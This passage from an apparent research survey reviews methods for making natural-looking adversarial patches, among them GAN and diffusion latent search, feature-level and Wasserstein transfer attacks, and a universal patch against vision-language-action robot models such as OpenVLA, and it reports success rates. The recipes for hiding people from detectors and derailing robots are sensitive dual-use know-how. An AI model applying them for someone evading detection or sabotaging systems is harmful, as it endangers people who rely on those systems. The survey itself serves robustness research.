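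In two surveys, each with 24 participants, people picked the patches that looked natural. Between 62.5% and 75% picked each of the three GAN patches shown in the paper. 8.3% picked a patch by Thys and colleagues, 50% picked another pixel-space patch, and 100% picked a real photograph of a dog.

### Flowers that produce a chosen label

Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, searched a generator's latent space for patches that fool classifiers, mostly into predicting a label chosen in advance. They trained a GAN on 945 pictures of flowers from the web. Their program draws a random latent vector of 128 numbers, generates a flower, cuts away its background and pastes it into the lower right corner of each photograph in a batch. The loss rewards the target class and penalises the true one.

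The search takes only 20 steps from each starting latent, and each step moves every number in the latent by 0.01. No number can end up more than 0.2 from where it began, so a clipping limit is unnecessary. If the flower does not fool the classifier often enough, the program draws a new latent and starts again. It tries many flowers and changes each one slightly, whereas the method of Hu and colleagues keeps a single latent and may move it far from its starting point.

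Doan and colleagues used 100 photographs to search for patches, then tested them on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Four flower patches, covering 10% to 20% of the picture, produced their target labels in 94.1% to 95.1% of cases. The success rate of one patch stayed between 91.8% and 96.5% across nine positions.

As a control, the group pasted 256 ordinary flower pictures, each covering about 20% of the image, into 1,000 photographs. The classifier's error rate, counting wrong labels of any kind, rose from 21.1% to 30.5%, so neither a bias towards flowers nor the covering of part of the scene can explain the attack. However, the choice of targets may have helped the attack. The four examples aim at "custard apple", "artichoke", "pineapple" and "conch", and the first three are plants with overlapping scales that look a little like petals. A flower classified as an artichoke is therefore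 weaker evidence of a disguised attack than one classified as a mobile phone. Doan and colleagues say they chose targets at random, and their printed flowers also produced labels such as "vase" and "cellphone".

In their first survey, 250 people voted on whether patches looked natural, judging three from each of three methods. The generated flowers received 90% of the possible votes, the patches of Brown and colleagues 12%, and those of Karmon and colleagues 0.4%. In a second survey, also with 250 people, photographs of real flowers received 97.2% and the generated flowers 89.6%.

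### Adding noise and removing it again

Lin and colleagues replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion and a text prompt. Their program first generates an ordinary picture from the prompt, for example of a dog. At every optimisation step it mixes noise into the latent $x_0$ of the current patch:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises to its maximum $T$. The frozen diffusion model removes the noise in three passes, guided by the same prompt. The program pastes the cleaned-up patch onto people, computes the detector loss and sends the gradient back through the three passes to $x_0$.

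The repeated denoising pulls the patch back towards pictures that fit the prompt, so the noise level partly plays the role of $\tau$ in a GAN search. Noise levels below about $0.3T$ gave results similar to adjusting a GAN latent directly. Above about $0.7T$, the model produced attractive pictures, but almost no gradient reached the latent and the attack stalled. Lin and colleagues chose levels between $0.4T$ and $0.6T$.

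In the study of diffusion patches, 114 people compared those patches with the GAN patches of Hu and colleagues. The table gives each detector's AP under a patch optimised on that detector, and the share of participants who found the diffusion patch more natural.

| Detector | AP, diffusion patch | AP, GAN patch | Preferred the diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 11.6% | 12.1% | 85% |
| YOLOv3 | 28.5% | 34.9% | 92% |
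| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.3% | 10.0% | 64% |
| YOLOv4 | 14.5% | 22.6% | 93% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.5% | 8.7% | 87% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.8% | 42.5% | 64% |

A better generator thus improved appearance without weakening the attack on the detector used in the optimisation. The advantage disappeared on other detectors. Across nine detectors, the diffusion patch made for YOLOv4-tiny gave an average AP of 38.4%, and the corresponding GAN patch gave 37.0%.

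The same participants also judged images one at a time. They called a real photograph natural in nearly 100% of votes, the diffusion patch in 69%, the GAN patch in 14% and the patch of Thys and colleagues in 3%.

### Searching the latent without gradients

A latent of 120 numbers is a much smaller search space than the 49,152 colour values of a 128 × 128 patch. This matters most to an attacker who has to estimate gradients from queries, since every additional value adds noise to the estimate. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, search BigGAN's latent with an evolution strategy. At each step the program adds random noise $\epsilon_i$, scaled by $\sigma$, to the current latent in $n$ different ways, generates the $n$ patches and records the loss $L_i$ of each. It then estimates the gradient as

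$$\nabla_z L \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i\, \epsilon_i$$

The program gives large weights to directions that led to high losses and moves the latent the opposite way. It clips the latent at $\tau = 10$. The loss includes a total variation penalty and a term that rewards patches that a separate ResNet50 classifies as the intended class.

Lapid and colleagues compared the method with other gradient-free attacks at a budget of 110,000 queries. The table shows the AP for people, using each method's best result among the settings tried.

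| Search | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100.0% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 72.4% | 95.4% |
| Evolution strategy on pixels | 77.7% | 77.9% | 71.8% | 67.2% | 87.7% |
| Random squares on pixels (Croce and colleagues) | 41.6% | 47.1% | 63.0% | 64.0% | 82.2% |
| Random search on the latent | 68.2% | 67.1% | 53.5% | 61.9% | 87.0% |
| Evolution strategy on the latent | 23.2% | 16.3% | 28.6% | 37.2% | 57.3% |

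The evolution strategy barely worked in pixel space, but it beat every other gradient-free attack in the latent space. Although its latent-space figures are the best of eight settings, even the worst setting beat those attacks on every detector. A small latent space is not enough for a strong attack, since random search in the same space did poorly. The method of Hu and colleagues, which has full access to gradients, was stronger on three of the five detectors, though by only about one point on SSD-L.

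Forty people rated the naturalness of three patches from each of three methods on a scale of 1 to 7, and the group converted the ratings to percentages. The new patches averaged 72%, those of Hu and colleagues 60% and those of Thys and colleagues 15%. Four groups have now included the GAN patches of Hu and colleagues in surveys, where they scored 62.5% to 75%, 14%, 60% and, in the AdvART study, 48%. The surveys used different patches, scales and instructions, so naturalness scores can't be compared reliably between them. In all four, however, the pixel-space patches of Thys and colleagues scored lower than those of Hu and colleagues.

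### Generators trained only to attack

Doan and colleagues also dropped the requirement that the patch look like a flower. They used the gradient to update the generator's weights, training the network to turn random latents into effective patches. These patches covered 2% of the picture. Over 14 target classes, they produced the chosen label in 98.1% of cases on Inception v3, compared with the 74.1% that Karmon and colleagues reported for clipped patches of that size. When only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were counted, the rates were 72.9% and 28.3%, respectively.

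The comparison suggests that optimising a network's weights can find stronger small patches than optimising pixels directly, at least with the settings that the two groups used. It does not show that natural-looking flowers work better than noise, because the retrained generator makes noise-like patterns and the flowers had to cover about 10% of the picture to work well.

*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) trains a generator to produce a repeating pattern that covers a whole piece of cloth. The method is called Toroidal-Cropping-based Expandable Generative Attack (TC-EGA). A single patch on the chest stops working when the wearer turns and the camera sees only part of it, which the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) calls the segment-missing problem. If every part of the cloth carries the pattern, some of it always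 faces the camera.

In the first stage, the attacker trains a fully convolutional network to turn an array of random numbers into a texture that hides people. The network applies the same filters everywhere, so a larger array gives a larger piece of texture. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the network and searches for the best input array, or latent.

Toroidal cropping ensures that the result can repeat without a seam. The program treats the array as if its right edge joined its left and its top joined its bottom. In a row of four values, 1, 2, 3, 4, a crop of three that starts at the last value contains 4, 1, 2, which is what a camera would capture where two copies of the row meet. Optimising random crops of this kind covers every view of the repeated pattern.

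The study tests simpler versions of the method to separate the contributions of the two stages. One version uses the trained generator with random latents and skips the search. Another has no generator and directly optimises a 300 × 300 pixel texture through wrapped crops of 150 × 150 pixels. The finished textures do not look natural, and the method does not require them to. It uses the generator to produce cloth patterns of any size.

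### Training the patch and the GAN together

Joint training adds the attack loss to the loss with which a GAN's generator normally learns. In the version that Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, describe, the generator minimises

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log D(G(z))\big] + \lambda L_{adv}$$

The first term falls when the discriminator $D$ classifies the patch as a real image, and the second falls when the patch fools the attacked model. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary GAN training. With a very large $\lambda$, the discriminator has little effect, and the generator is trained mainly to fool the attacked model.

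*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner, 2022) describes two earlier systems of this type. PhysGAN makes roadside posters that mislead a model steering a car, and its discriminator compares them with real signs. PS-GAN turns an existing picture into an adversarial patch and uses an attention model to choose where to place it. PS-GAN makes a separate patch for each image, as Doan and colleagues point out, so its patches are not universal.

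Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried to train a flower GAN and a patch together, and found that the order of the updates mattered. With one generator update per round, the patches were badly distorted and had no effect on the detection of nearby objects. Adding a second update, driven by the detector's loss, produced recognisable flowers, though a dandelion could become a daisy as training went on. A third version, which updated the generator after both the discriminator and the patch, suppressed more detections but no longer produced flowers.

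The group then compared universal patches at a fixed position in street scenes. These patches were meant to suppress detection of the objects around them as well as those under them. The table gives YOLOv3's AP for people.

| Patch | AP for people |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3% |
| Black square | 55.2% |
| Pixel-space optimisation | 28.4% |
| Latent search, frozen BigGAN | 32.0–41.8% |
| Latent search, frozen small GAN | 41.2% |
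| Joint training, small GAN | 46.0% |

The last two rows use the same GAN architecture, and the frozen generator did slightly better. The test set had only 45 photographs, so the ranking of the generator-based patches is uncertain. The average over all object classes doesn't help rank them, since the black square alone lowered it from 43.8% to 4.2%. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also found the pictures from frozen generators more realistic, although they tried joint training only with the small GAN.

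### Conditional and latent-diffusion patches since 2025

Newer attacks combine the designs. *Seeing Isn't Believing* trains a network that receives an ordinary picture $\delta$, the seed, and returns an adversarial version $G(\delta)$. Its loss has three parts:

$$L = -\log P_{target} + \|G(\delta) - \delta\|_2^2 + \|\phi(G(\delta)) - \phi(\delta)\|_2^2$$

The second term compares pixels, and the third compares the activations $\phi$ of a frozen VGG16. None of the three terms involves a discriminator, so the model is in effect an attack network trained with two similarity penalties, although the paper calls it a conditional GAN.

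Patches of 64 × 64 pixels, about 8% of the picture, had success rates above 99.5% on six ImageNet classifiers when the attack placed each patch where a surrogate ResNet50 was most sensitive to the target class. At random positions, success rates ranged from 9% to 88%. The flower patches of Doan and colleagues depended far less on position, so the newer patches are less universal, even though their best success rates are higher.

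The paper describes its attack as black-box, but training follows the gradient of the target class's probability, which ordinarily requires access to the model. The paper also reports a success rate of only about 74% with the attack term alone, compared with nearly 100% with the full loss. Extra penalties cannot make the strongest possible patch stronger, so the attack-only training probably got stuck on a weaker one.

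Claudel and colleagues attack systems that recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras. These systems turn each picture into a vector and look for similar vectors. The attack uses a network that outputs a change $\delta$, which they add to the latent $l$ of a picture from a frozen latent diffusion model. The model's decoder then turns $l + \delta$ into a patch. A penalty on changes in the latent's size replaces the hard limit $\tau$. Once trained, the network makes a patch in a single pass.

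The next table shows the mean average precision of two recognition systems, only one of which the attacker had access to. Mean average precision is high when the other pictures of a person come first in the search results.

| Patch | System used in training | Unknown system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Random | 75% | 68% |
| Adversarial, unconstrained | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial, natural-looking | 5% | 43% |

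Requiring patches to look natural made them slightly less effective on the known system and much less effective on the unknown one. A study that tests patches only on the model they were made for can therefore underestimate this loss. Claudel and colleagues tried both a jointly trained GAN and the diffusion model but report a single result for natural-looking patches, so the table does not show which was better. Their network also makes a new patch for each photograph, and a universal patch would be even more constrained.

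### Pictures that the generator cannot draw

Guesmi and colleagues object in the AdvART paper that a generator limits the attacker to objects it was trained to produce. The attacker can get around this limit by switching generators. Doan and colleagues trained their generator on fewer than a thousand unlabelled pictures, and a text-to-image model needs only a new prompt to produce a new subject.

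Changing the subject can weaken the attack, though. When Hu and colleagues replaced the dog with a bulbul, AP on YOLOv2 rose from 12.1% to 23.4%. On YOLOv4-tiny, it rose from 8.7% to 25.2% with a peacock, and to between 34% and 40% with anime faces from a different generator, StyleGAN2. With a penguin, AP on YOLOv3-tiny rose by less than three percentage points.

A more serious form of the objection is that a small latent space may contain no image that is natural, effective and robust to every change of view. Hu and colleagues tested this by optimising patches with and without random transformations, then evaluating them under the same transformations. The table gives the AP of YOLOv4-tiny.

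| Transformation in the test | Optimised without it | Optimised with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation in the plane of the picture | 13.4% | 10.2% |
| Creases | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| Random shifts | 30.2% | 31.6% |
| Random occlusion | 34.9% | 37.3% |
| All transformations together | 63.4% | 60.4% |

Expectation over transformation gave a clear benefit only for rotation here, and when all the transformations were combined, the patch was nearly useless with or without it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the latent space is too limited. Unstable training may also have contributed, since they found that blur and occlusion often led to unrealistic patches.

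Guesmi and colleagues avoid the limitation by optimising pixels towards a chosen artwork. On a printed T-shirt, their patch hid the wearer from YOLOv4-tiny in 72% of cases, compared with 55% for the GAN patch. Generator-based patches can also work in print. Lin and colleagues simulated changes in lighting, contrast and noise, and their patch lowered AP on filmed T-shirt wearers to about 23% both indoors and outdoors.

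### The luck of the starting latent

Guesmi and colleagues also reran the method of Hu and colleagues from different starting latents and show several runs that ended in unrealistic patterns, but they do not report how often this happened. The survey by Lapid and colleagues suggests similar variation, because the three GAN patches they took from Hu and colleagues scored 25%, 54% and 100% for naturalness.

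Restarting is the obvious remedy, and Doan and colleagues built it into their algorithm. It takes more computation, and a person or a program has to judge which results look natural. Pixel-space attacks that imitate a picture also depend on a starting choice. AdvART patches based on four different artworks gave APs from 9.9% to 15.1%. But the AdvART attacker, unlike one using a generator, knows in advance roughly what the patch will look like.

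### When the search leaves the photographs behind

A frozen generator can still produce unnatural pictures, because $G$ turns any list of numbers into an image, including lists unlike those used in training. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that their flower patches grew darker with every round of optimisation. A BigGAN daisy optimised on a single street photograph was completely black after 7,000 rounds, but it still kept the detector from finding the person beside it.

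One remedy, mixing random values into the patch, kept the BigGAN flower visible against a black background but turned the small GAN's flowers into something like noise. A second, randomly changing the patch's brightness, contrast and noise before pasting it, worked better and gave a daisy in what looks like a field. But in the universal version, the small GAN's flower was no longer recognisable even with these changes.

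Lapid and colleagues also found that their patches often became abstract, so they added the ResNet50 term to the loss. Doubling the term's weight weakened the attack somewhat, raising the best AP on all five detectors by two to six points.

In Lin and colleagues' method, the text prompt also keeps the patch realistic. When they removed the prompt after generating the first picture, the patch lost its natural look, but AP on YOLOv4-tiny fell only from 8.5% to 8.2%, so giving up realism barely strengthened the attack in this one test.

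## Attacks that change features instead of pixels

The attacks on frozen generators described so far change the latent at the generator's input. Casper and colleagues instead optimise activations inside the generator, and call the result a feature-level attack. Other researchers use very similar terms for attacks that optimise a patch's pixels to disturb activations inside the attacked model. These attacks use features in the loss, called an intermediate-feature loss, rather than as the variables being optimised.

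| | Feature-level attack | Intermediate-feature loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whose activations matter | The generator's | The attacked model's |
| Their role | The attacker adjusts them | The loss measures them |
| Usual aim | A patch that people can describe | Success on other models or tasks |
| Usual variables | Numbers inside a generator | Pixels |

### Editing a generator from the inside

BigGAN builds an image in a series of blocks, each passing a grid of activations to the next. Casper and colleagues optimise a change $\delta$ to the output of one of these blocks. They found that small changes to the generator's input helped as well.

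The four-pixel generator from the latent search shows what the attacker gains. Suppose it has an inner layer of three numbers, $h$, and that its last step is

$$G(h) = 0.5 + 0.1\,h_1(1,1,1,1) + 0.1\,h_2(1,1,-1,-1) + 0.1\,h_3(1,-1,0,0)$$

The latent sets $h_1$ and $h_2$, while $h_3$ is zero for every latent. Searching through latents can raise the score $3x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + x_4$ by at most 2, because no latent darkens only the second pixel. An attacker who edits the inner layer can set $h$ to (2.5, −2.5, 5), which makes the second pixel black and the others white. This raises the score by 3, as much as free control of the pixels would. However, no latent produces these activations, so the generator was not trained to turn them into a natural picture. Editing the inner layer therefore gives the attacker more freedom than searching through latents, but makes the patch more likely to look strange.

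Casper and colleagues tried three ways of getting the feature into an image. In a patch attack, the generator produces a small picture, which the program pastes over one sixteenth of a photograph. A region attack changes an image while the generator is producing it. It replaces the activations in a square of positions in one layer's grid, across all channels, with learned values. The remaining layers then produce the whole image, so the new feature can blend into its surroundings. This attack works only on generated images, since a photograph has no generator activations to replace.

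The generalised patch removes this restriction by cutting the feature out. The program compares the image before and after a region attack, smooths the differences and keeps the tenth of the pixels that changed most. This area can have any shape, and the attacker can paste it into other pictures. Patch attacks generally worked best of the three. The group also tried changing a quarter of a layer's channels across the whole image, but found it hard to make this attack universal.

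### The disguise terms

The attack minimises the cross-entropy for the target class $y$, averaged over random images, positions and transformations, plus a regularisation term. For an altered image $a$, the full version of that term is

$$L_{reg}(a) = \lambda_1 TV(a) + \lambda_2 L_D(P(a)) + \lambda_3 H\big(C'(P(a))\big) - \lambda_4 L_{CE}\big(C'(P(a)),\, y\big)$$

$TV$ is the total variation, and $P$ extracts the patch and enlarges it to a full image. $L_D$ is low when BigGAN's discriminator classifies the enlarged patch as real. $C'$ is an auxiliary classifier, and $H$ is the entropy of its output probabilities $q_k$:

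$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

Entropy is low when the classifier strongly favours one class, so this term pushes the patch towards resembling one particular class. $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy for the target class, and it has a minus sign, so the loss falls when the auxiliary classifier gives that class a low probability.

An example with three classes shows how the last two terms work together. The target is "fly" and both weights are 1.

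| Probabilities (fly, banana, toaster) | Entropy | Cross-entropy for "fly" | Entropy minus cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.39 | 3.00 | −2.60 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

A patch that looks like a banana gets the best score, but one that looks like a toaster would score equally well, because the loss does not specify which object the optimisation should use as a disguise. Without the entropy term, a texture classified as half banana and half toaster would also score as well.

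The group used adversarially trained auxiliary classifiers because ordinary ones respond to patterns that people do not see, and found that this made the patches easier to interpret. The auxiliary classifier classifies the patch at full size, so the crane patch could pass as a crane and still suggest a pufferfish when shrunk.

### Seven versions of the attack

To find out what each part contributes, Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the patch attack on a ResNet50:

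| Version | Generator | Discriminator term | Entropy term | Cross-entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No generator | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No discriminator term | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No entropy term | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No cross-entropy term | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generator only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pixel-space optimisation | No | No | No | No |

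For each version, they drew random target classes and made patches until they had 250 that the ResNet50 did not classify as the target on their own. They then pasted each patch into 100 pictures and averaged the network's confidence in the target class. The pixel-space patches, made with the method of Brown and colleagues, had the weakest effect of all seven versions and the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. As a control, they cut random squares from the centre of real pictures of the target class, which gave an average confidence of 0.0018.

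The full method and the version without the discriminator term did best on the group's measure of realism. The discriminator was meant to make the patch look real, but it seems to add little when the other terms are present.

The comparison's ranking is weaker evidence about pixel-space attacks in general than it appears. The group discarded every patch that the network recognised as the target class. A pixel-space patch can succeed by developing patterns typical of that class, but a patch that does this well is likely to be discarded. The remaining pixel-space patches may therefore be weaker than those used by an attacker who doesn't care about disguise.

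The paper calls the pixel-space version unregularised, but it had the same total variation penalty as the others and started from an image made by the generator instead of from noise. Some of its patches still faintly resembled that image, although they had more fine detail and less coherent objects than the generator's patches. A pixel-space attack without the penalty and with a random start might look even less coherent, and the experiment did not test how strong it would be.

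The fairest test of the generator itself compares the "generator only" version with pixel-space optimisation, since neither used the disguise terms and everything else was the same. The generator version performed better. This supports the idea that a generator helps to find patches that are both strong and disguised, at least when they are tested on the network used for the optimisation and both methods use identical settings, even though they optimise very different sets of variables.

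### Printed patches and other networks

To test the attack physically, the group made another 100 patches with the full method and printed the ten with the highest average confidence. They photographed each one beside nine objects, including a backpack, a banana and a toaster, all of which the network classified correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, the average confidence in the target class was 0.312, more than half the same patches' digital average.

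The standard deviation was 0.318, slightly larger than the average, so the patches worked very unevenly. The 90 results are not independent, because they come from only ten patches and nine objects. These ten patches were the best of 100, so a typical patch would probably do worse. The group printed no pixel-space patches for comparison.

The transfer test optimised patches on seven networks: AlexNet, VGG19, Inception v3, DenseNet121, a vision transformer and two adversarially trained ResNet50s. It then used the patches to attack an ordinary ResNet50. Many patches failed, but a sizable fraction reached an average confidence above 0.1, and the paper shows the best five of 64. This proves that transfer is possible, but the case is fairly easy because two of the seven networks had the same architecture as the attacked one.

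Each run of the attack yields a single patch, and requiring that patch to be universal, robust and disguised at once makes runs slower and more likely to fail. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore fine-tuned the generator's weights so that it could produce many different patches quickly. They concede that people often find machine-made features hard to describe. Yun and colleagues developed this variant further for *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), using a loss that also penalises patches for resembling the target class. Both variants are generator-based, but they change the activations only indirectly, through the weights.

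### Attacking features without knowing the task

The usual attack loss depends on the model's final output, so the optimisation can exploit details of the last layer that no other model shares. An intermediate-feature loss instead measures how much the patch disturbs the model's internal representation of the picture. If different models represent pictures in similar ways, a patch optimised this way might work on more of them.

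*Carpet-bombing patch* tests the simplest version of this idea. The attack makes the features of the patched picture as different as possible from those of the clean one:

$$\max_\delta \; \sum_{l} \sum_{k} \big\| \big(f_l(x_\delta)_k - f_l(x)_k\big) \odot m_l \big\|_2$$

Here $f_l(x)_k$ is the $k$th channel of activations in layer $l$, and $x_\delta$ is the picture with the patch. The mask $m_l$ is 0 where the patch lies and 1 everywhere else, so changes to the activations at the patch's own position do not count. The formula contains no label or target class, so the attacker does not need to know whether the network classifies pictures or finds objects in them.

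The group tested it on three tasks, using a separate patch for each network. For segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, the score is the average overlap between predicted and true areas.

| Task and network | No patch | Patch using the task's own loss | Carpet-bombing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy, ResNet50 | 76.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Mean average precision, YOLOv2 | 72.8% | 52.3% | 59.0% |
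| Segmentation overlap, BiSeNet | 69.0% | 44.6% | 43.1% |

Ignoring the task made the attack only slightly less effective, except against the detector. The attacker also does not need photographs like those the model classifies. Patches optimised on street scenes or on a general collection of object photographs also brought the ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet below 1%.

However, the 50 × 50 pixel patch, which stayed in the top left corner, did not transfer well. The next table compares it with a faint perturbation optimised for the same purpose on the same layer of the ResNet50.

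| Attack | Accuracy of ResNet50 | Accuracy of ResNet18, not used in the optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 70.1% |
| Faint perturbation | 16.1% | 33.2% |
| Patch | 0.7% | 63.0% |

The patch was much stronger than the perturbation on the first network and much weaker on the second, although the two networks are closely related. To find out why, the group looked at which channels each attack disturbed. The patch concentrated on about 13% of them, while the perturbation affected many channels more or less at random. The group then forced the patch to attack the channels that the perturbation had disturbed most. This patch changed those channels about ten times as much as before, but it transferred no better.

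The position of the changed activations may matter more than their channels. The perturbation altered activations across the whole grid, while the patch mainly altered those near it. This local effect almost disappeared on the ResNet18. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that patches against convolutional segmentation networks also mostly changed nearby predictions, and that a patch made for one model had practically no effect on the others.

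Another experiment limits the claim that such a patch works on any task. The group made a patch for the classifier Darknet-19, then retrained that network into the detector YOLOv2. The patch's effect on the features shrank quickly, and after 600 training steps it disturbed a different set of channels. An attacker who knows only the original network can therefore expect the patch to work on a new task only if retraining barely changed the weights.

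How well a feature attack transfers depends heavily on which features its loss targets. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of making faint perturbations transfer. The perturbations were optimised on a ResNet50, and success was averaged over 13 models and defended systems. A standard attack on the output averaged 38.3%. Some intermediate-feature losses did worse, but the best averaged 71.6% by suppressing features specific to the ResNet50 and strengthening those likely to be shared. The carpet-bombing patch only pushes features away from their normal values, so it is a weak test of feature attacks in general.

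### Moving pictures towards a whole class

Inkawhich and colleagues designed a method for faint perturbations that picks one picture of the target class and pulls the features of every attacked picture towards it. The group behind the carpet-bombing patch later adapted this method to patches in *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2024). They found that the result depended heavily on the target picture. With three different pictures of an Australian terrier and the same source network, average success on other networks was 8.3%, 1.7% and 0.1%.

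They therefore replaced the single picture with a collection. Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the feature vectors of $n$ patched pictures and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ those of $n$ real pictures of the target class. The squared Wasserstein distance pairs them off in the cheapest way:

$$W^2 = \min_{\sigma} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \| u_i - v_{\sigma(i)} \|_2^2$$

The minimum is over all ways $\sigma$ of matching each patched picture with a different target picture. The attack changes the patch to reduce this distance, with the usual total variation penalty and random transformations. A faster "sliced" version projects the vectors onto 500 random directions and compares them along each one, where sorting the values gives the best pairs.

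Suppose each picture has a single feature, with values of 1, 2 and 6 for the patched pictures and 4, 5 and 9 for the target class. Pairing them in order gives an average squared distance of 9. If the patch adds 3 to every value, the distance falls to zero. If the attacker instead aims at the one picture with the value 5, no common shift can bring the average squared distance below 4.67, because the three patched pictures differ from each other. Yu and colleagues found that a universal patch adds nearly the same vector to the features of every picture. Such a patch can therefore shift a whole collection much more easily than it can move every picture to the same point.

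To measure transfer, the group optimised each patch on one ImageNet network and tested it on others. The patches were 70 to 90 pixels wide, covered 10% to 16% of the picture, and lay away from the centre. The table shows how often patches from different kinds of source network produced the target class, averaged over six families of networks. The older and newer convolutional networks differ mainly in how they were trained, and DeiT and Swin are transformers.

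| Source network | Output loss (Brown and colleagues) | One target picture | Wasserstein, exact | Wasserstein, sliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional | 10.2% | 4.4% | 11.9% | 7.6% |
| Newer ResNet50 | 6.3% | 1.7% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| EfficientNet | 15.5% | 6.3% | 15.2% | 10.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.6% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 10.8% |
| DeiT | 3.4% | 13.6% | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| Swin | 2.1% | 9.3% | 21.1% | 22.6% |

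With the most favourable source for each loss, the new loss scores 22.6% and the output loss 15.5%. Nearly all of this advantage comes from ConvNeXt, DeiT and Swin, where the output loss hardly transfers. The two losses are practically equal on EfficientNet, and also when the source is an adversarially trained network (19.4% for the exact version of the new loss and 20.0% for the output loss). A loss on features seems to improve transfer mainly from networks that are otherwise poor sources.

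An experiment by Labarbarie and colleagues helps to explain the difference. They retrained only the final linear layer of a Swin network, starting from scratch. The new network was as accurate as the old one, but the success of patches made with the output loss of Brown and colleagues dropped by 61%, compared with 6% for the exact Wasserstein loss and less than 1% for the sliced version. The output-loss patches had evidently exploited the particular weights of the final layer. The feature-based patches do not depend on that layer, but the experiment doesn't show that they transfer to a network with different features, and the table suggests that they often don't.

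The attack worked best on features from layers near the classifier. With Swin as the source model, the success rate was 21.1% when attacking the last layer before the classifier and 17.3% when attacking an earlier one. Attacking both together raised it to 23.5%, but adding a third, still earlier layer reduced it to 14.7%. The group suggests that most layers do not represent the target class clearly enough to serve as a goal. The attack also needs many pictures of that class, since success rose with their number.

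The group printed patches designed to produce the label "bird house" and filmed them beside a banana, a cup and a keyboard. The exact and sliced versions succeeded in 29.3% and 23.4% of cases on networks not used in the optimisation. The version with one target picture reached 9.3%, and all other methods stayed below 2%. These results exaggerate the gap because every method had to use Swin as its source, which is the best choice for the Wasserstein loss but one of the worst for the output loss of Brown and colleagues.

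Labarbarie and colleagues also tested the feature-level attack of Casper and colleagues. Its best average success rate was 3.8%, about a quarter of the rate for pixel-space optimisation with the same kind of output loss. The flower patches of Doan and colleagues reached only 2.1%, little more than real pictures of the target class (1.4%). Casper and colleagues had found the opposite order, but they measured confidence on the network used in the optimisation and kept only disguised patches. Labarbarie and colleagues measured success on other networks and did not filter the patches. A generator may well help an attacker find strong disguised patches for a known model and still hinder transfer to other models.

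### A universal patch against robots

Lu and colleagues attack vision-language-action models with an intermediate-feature loss. Their method, UPA-RFAS, optimises one patch of 50 × 50 pixels, or 5% of the camera image, on the robot model OpenVLA-7B. Its main objective adds the total change that the patch causes in the visual features to a contrastive term, which turns the features of each patched image away from those of its clean original. The first term mostly controls the size of the change and the second its direction.

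The group justifies the approach with a short derivation. Assume that the features of the hidden model are a linear function of those of the known model, given by a matrix $A$, apart from an error. If the patch changes that error by at most $\varepsilon$, and changes the known model's features by $\Delta z$, then the change $\Delta g$ in the hidden model satisfies

$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \;\geq\; \sigma_{min}(A)\, \|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

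Here $\sigma_{min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. If this factor is not close to zero, a large enough change in the known model's features must also change the hidden model's features. With made-up values of 0.1 for the factor, 20 for the change and 3 for $\varepsilon$, the bound is −1, so it doesn't guarantee any change in the hidden model. In the group's measurements, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the hidden model's features. That makes some transfer plausible, but it leaves considerable error, and a patch may push the features to values where the map fits less well.

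The method has three further parts. Before each round of patch updates, it computes a faint perturbation of each picture that weakens the patch, so the updates have to make the patch work despite it. An attention loss shifts the model's attention from the objects named in the instruction to the patch. A semantic loss moves the patch's features towards words such as "pick up" or "left" and away from the robot's instruction.

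Lu and colleagues tested the patch in a simulator on models they had not used to optimise it. OpenVLA-oft and OpenVLA-oft-w are fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA, while $\pi_0$ differs in both architecture and training data. They made one patch on a source model trained in simulation and another on a model trained with real-world recordings. The table gives the share of tasks the robot completed, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

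| Hidden model | Source model's training | No patch | Best earlier attack | UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w | Simulation | 98.3% | 41.3% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-oft-w | Real world | 98.3% | 65.0% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-oft | Simulation | 97.0% | 60.8% | 43.5% |
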